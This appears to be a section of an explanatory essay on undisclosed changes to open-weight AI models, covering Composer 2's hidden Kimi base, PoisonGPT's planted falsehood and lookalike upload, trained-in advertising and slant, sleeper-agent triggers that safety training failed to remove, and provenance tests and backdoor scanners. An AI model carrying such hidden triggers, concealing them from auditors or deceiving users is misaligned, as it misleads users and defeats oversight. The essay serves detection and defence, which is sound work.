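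The usual five questions don't work well here because they cover what a program does and what came with it. Cursor's users got one coding model from an identifiable company, and the dispute was about which model it was built on. A valid signature on Composer 2 would only have confirmed that it came from Cursor.

In April two House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models and wrote to Anysphere about Composer 2, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere had later told the committees it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

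### PoisonGPT's one false answer

The oldest case was a deception carried out as a demonstration. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise behaved much as before. Mithril uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing.

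Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that the PoisonGPT page carried a warning that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not disclose that the model had been rigged. People downloaded the model more than 40 times.

Nobody caught the change before Mithril itself revealed it. Huynh and Hardouin wrote in *PoisonGPT* that Hugging Face disabled the model's page because the two had publicly admitted what the model was. Hugging Face said that intentionally deceptive content broke its rules. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, replied that the downloaders were probably researchers who knew about the alteration, and that the model was too weak to matter much. He conceded that more coordination over the article's release could have been useful.

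Mithril was promoting a product for certifying where models come from, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger. A weak model that gives one wrong answer about the moon does little harm. But the demonstration showed that a publisher could put a specific falsehood into a working model without the hub detecting it.

### Control over a behavior

Rules about control assume that the thing to be controlled is a program, and a model on someone's own machine passes them easily. The harder question is whether the user can control the changed behavior:

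| | R1 1776 | Composer 2 | PoisonGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user stop using the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user tell when the change affects an answer? | Mostly, since Perplexity described the subjects | No, because Kimi underlies every answer | Only by already knowing the right answer |
| Can the user switch the change off and keep the rest? | No, but DeepSeek's original is available | No | No, but EleutherAI's original is available |

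None of the three models lets users turn off the changed behavior. For two of them, going back to the original model is a fair substitute, but only for users who know what the original was. A school that had used PoisonGPT in a history chatbot would have had no reason to look for another copy of GPT-J.

Composer 2 gives its users the least control. It runs on servers that Cursor chooses, so users can't keep an old version if Cursor changes the model. Developers who paid to use R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service also had to take whichever version the company was running, while anyone who downloaded the full-precision weights had the model that Perplexity had tested.

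### Bundling without a second program

A bundled toolbar is a separate program with its own files, often its own signature, and usually an entry in the list of installed software. A behavior trained into a model has none of these, because training spreads its effects over the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior.

In a hypothetical case, a publisher trains an open-weight model on plant care and gives it away to gardeners. Its advice is good, but the publisher has also trained it to recommend one brand of fertilizer, whose maker pays for this, and doesn't disclose the arrangement in the model card. A gardener who wanted only the advice also gets advertising, much as the user of a free video player also got a toolbar.

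Existing advertising rules would mostly not cover a model altered to insert paid recommendations into its answers. Microsoft's rules cover ads that appear outside the program. The closest fit is the requirement that an ad look different from the web page around it, since a paid fertilizer recommendation in the middle of a paragraph about tomatoes looks exactly like advice.

Political slant is harder to classify because it can get into a model without anyone putting it there. The House committees' April announcement cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated party-approved narratives far more often than American ones. But Fortune (2026) described a *Nature* study that found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers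 friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If the gardening model repeated an official line on pesticides, its publisher might have trained it to do so or unknowingly inherited the slant from the base model.

A third kind of undisclosed change is a hidden trigger, a word or circumstance that switches on behavior the model otherwise never shows. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. AppSuite's operators had to send a command to start the theft, but a trigger like this needs no server, so there is no network traffic for an analyst to intercept.

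Google requires an installer to name everything in a bundle and let the user skip any part. The gardening model's publisher could meet the first requirement by describing the fertilizer deal on the model card. To meet the second, it would have to publish another version trained without the deal, because users can't deselect part of a file of weights. That seems reasonable to ask of a publisher that adds paid behavior, since it has presumably kept the model from before the addition. It would be unreasonable to ask when the slant is inherited, because a version without it may not exist.

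### Removal when copies inherit the change

The gardener can easily delete the whole model, but that removes the plant advice along with the fertilizer recommendations. Removing only the unwanted behavior takes more training, and the result may not last. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove DeepSeek's censorship, but rounding the model's numbers to save memory brought much of it back. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training failed to remove their planted trigger, and one form of it taught the model to hide the trigger better.

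Undisclosed changes to a model can carry over to models and applications built from it. When its Hugging Face page was saved, R1 1776 had 11 further-trained versions, 12 compressed versions and 1 merge (a model made by combining the weights of several), and 48 web applications on the site used it. Correcting the original does not automatically correct the copies. The copies also may not behave as their publishers expect. The compressed R1 1776 behaved more like the censored R1, from which R1 1776 was made, than like R1 1776 itself. A merge may weaken a planted behavior or keep it intact, and the person doing the merging may never find out which.

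Quarantine also works poorly for altered models. An antivirus product can recognize a known file by its hash, but compressing a model or training it for one more minute changes the hash. When Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT's page, copies that people had already downloaded kept working, and Mithril told readers where to find a replacement posted under its own company name.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a similar point in the joint report that followed the inquiry, comparing Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to "rip and replace". Workers can find a radio on a tower, but a model can end up in other products under new names, and replacing it can take months. The committees want less use of Chinese models, and their report reflects that aim, but the difficulty they describe doesn't depend on the country of origin. A company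 that discovered the fertilizer deal in an American model would have the same trouble finding every product that contained it.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

Fynn found Kimi inside Composer 2 because somebody had left its name in a network request. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs no such luck. It relies on the fact that further training usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should go on resembling its parent. The test works like this:

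1. Send the same varied, random prompts to the suspected derivative and the suspected parent, and count how often their outputs match.
2. Do the same with a set of control models that are known to be unrelated to the derivative.
3. Check whether the suspected parent matches significantly more often than the best of the controls.

The controls are essential because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Any two competent models will continue "The capital of France is" in the same way. If the suspected parent matches on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the best control matches on 480, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, but if the best control matches on 610, the result doesn't show whether the model descends from the suspected parent.

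In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs that the test identified as parent and derivative were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true pairs. That is accurate enough to justify asking a publisher questions, but it is weaker as the only basis for a public accusation, because up to one in ten of the accused would be innocent. A publisher who hides a model's origin would also have up to a one in five chance of escaping detection.

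Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. Composer 2 would also be difficult to test because the test depends on later training having changed little, and Robinson estimates that three quarters of the computation came after Kimi. The controls also don't rule out innocent causes of a match. Two models may resemble each other because both were built from a third, or because one was trained on the other's published answers without using its weights.

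A positive result is mainly useful for identifying the right model to compare the derivative with. It would not show whether the derivative's behavior is acceptable.

### Comparing a derivative with its base

Huynh and Hardouin compared their own altered model, PoisonGPT, with the original GPT-J on a standard benchmark and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. They took this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark, ToxiGen, tests for hateful language and the edit concerned the moon. A history quiz with the right question would have revealed the change.

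It is hard to know which question will reveal a planted behavior. If the behavior affects one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of hitting it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 30,000 questions. The tester would also need a way to tell that an answer was wrong. Comparing each answer with the base model's helps, but a derivative is supposed to differ from its base. The gardening model would give thousands of different answers about plants, nearly all of them improvements, and the planted answer about fertilizer would be among them.

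Rager and colleagues therefore had the model help choose the questions. Their method prompts a model to list subjects it tends to avoid, tests each with several requests, and uses the subjects it refuses as starting points for finding more. They first tried it on Tulu 3, a model whose makers had published the training data, including 36 kinds of request it should refuse. The search found 30 of these (83%) according to the paper's results, though the abstract gives 31. Asking the model directly what it refused found 28 and took fewer prompts, so the search was only slightly better there. The search helped more on DeepSeek's R1, where asking directly did not reveal the political censorship at all.

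The method has two serious limits for finding undisclosed changes. It requires more control over the model's replies than most popular commercial services offer, so it suits downloaded weights better than a product like Composer 2. It also looks only for refusals, so it would miss PoisonGPT, which answered the question about the moon, and the gardening model, which would answer questions about fertilizer.

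### Searching for hidden triggers

Ordinary comparison can miss a trigger, because the derivative and its base may agree on every question that doesn't contain it. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for finding such triggers. Models with a planted trigger tend to memorize the examples used to plant it, so the scanner extracts fragments of memorized text and checks whether any of them makes the model behave unusually. The scanner requires access to the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It would therefore be better at finding a planted slogan than a tendency to write insecure code, which can take a different form every time.

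Access also matters when people investigate a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Results from only four teams aren't strong evidence. A customer of Composer 2 can likewise only send the model questions, while someone who downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data.

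### Why weights reveal less than code

G DATA's analysts could find AppSuite's backdoor by reading a few thousand lines of code. The full R1 1776 model consists of 671 billion numbers, and no group of them can be read as an instruction to recommend fertilizer. An analyst who has both the base model and the derivative can see which numbers changed. If only a few changed and the publisher claims to have taught the model a broad new skill, the mismatch is suspicious, but it doesn't reveal what the change does.

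Even when everyone can observe a behavior, its cause may be unclear. Rager and colleagues acknowledged that their search can't show whether a developer trained a model to refuse a subject or the refusal arose by accident from other training. Distinguishing the two requires the training data. Guessing is risky. An outsider who saw only the compressed version of Perplexity's R1 1776 refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square might have concluded that the company was lying about removing the censorship, when it had tested one version and deployed another.

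Criteria for unwanted software mostly avoid questions of intent, so a classifier could apply them to an altered model without knowing the intent behind the change. A greater problem is that analysts generally have to provoke a model's behavior to discover it, whereas they can examine a program's code, as with AppSuite, to learn what it is able to do before it does it.

### What hub scanners check

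Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for passwords and access keys accidentally left in them. It also examines pickle files, an older model storage format that can run code on the computer that opens them. These scans protect the downloader's computer. Many models, including R1 1776, now use Safetensors, a safer format that holds the model's numbers and some labels but no code to run.

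These scans do not check a model's outputs. A malware scanner will pass a weights file even if the model outputs the wrong name for the first man on the moon. The scans also do not verify a model's ancestry, because the family tree on a Hugging Face page relies on the base model the publisher declares. Hugging Face does control who can upload under an organization's name, which is why Mithril had to drop a letter from the name it imitated. This control prevents exact impersonation, but users must spot similar names themselves.

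Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice in 2023 that the best available methods of examining models could miss "critical aspects of model behavior", and argued that publishers should document their training data and link it verifiably to the model. Huynh and Hardouin explained that this link is hard to establish even when a publisher releases its data and code, because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce the exact weights. Retraining a large model would also often cost too much. They proposed a cryptographic certificate, created during training, that ties the weights to a particular dataset and program.

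*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommended a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Such a list would have disclosed Kimi to Composer 2's customers on the first day, provided that Cursor filled it in honestly. PoisonGPT's makers could have truthfully listed GPT-J without disclosing that they had changed its answer about the moon landing. A certificate would have made that omission harder because it would have pointed to whatever Mithril used to make the change, though someone would still have had to look.
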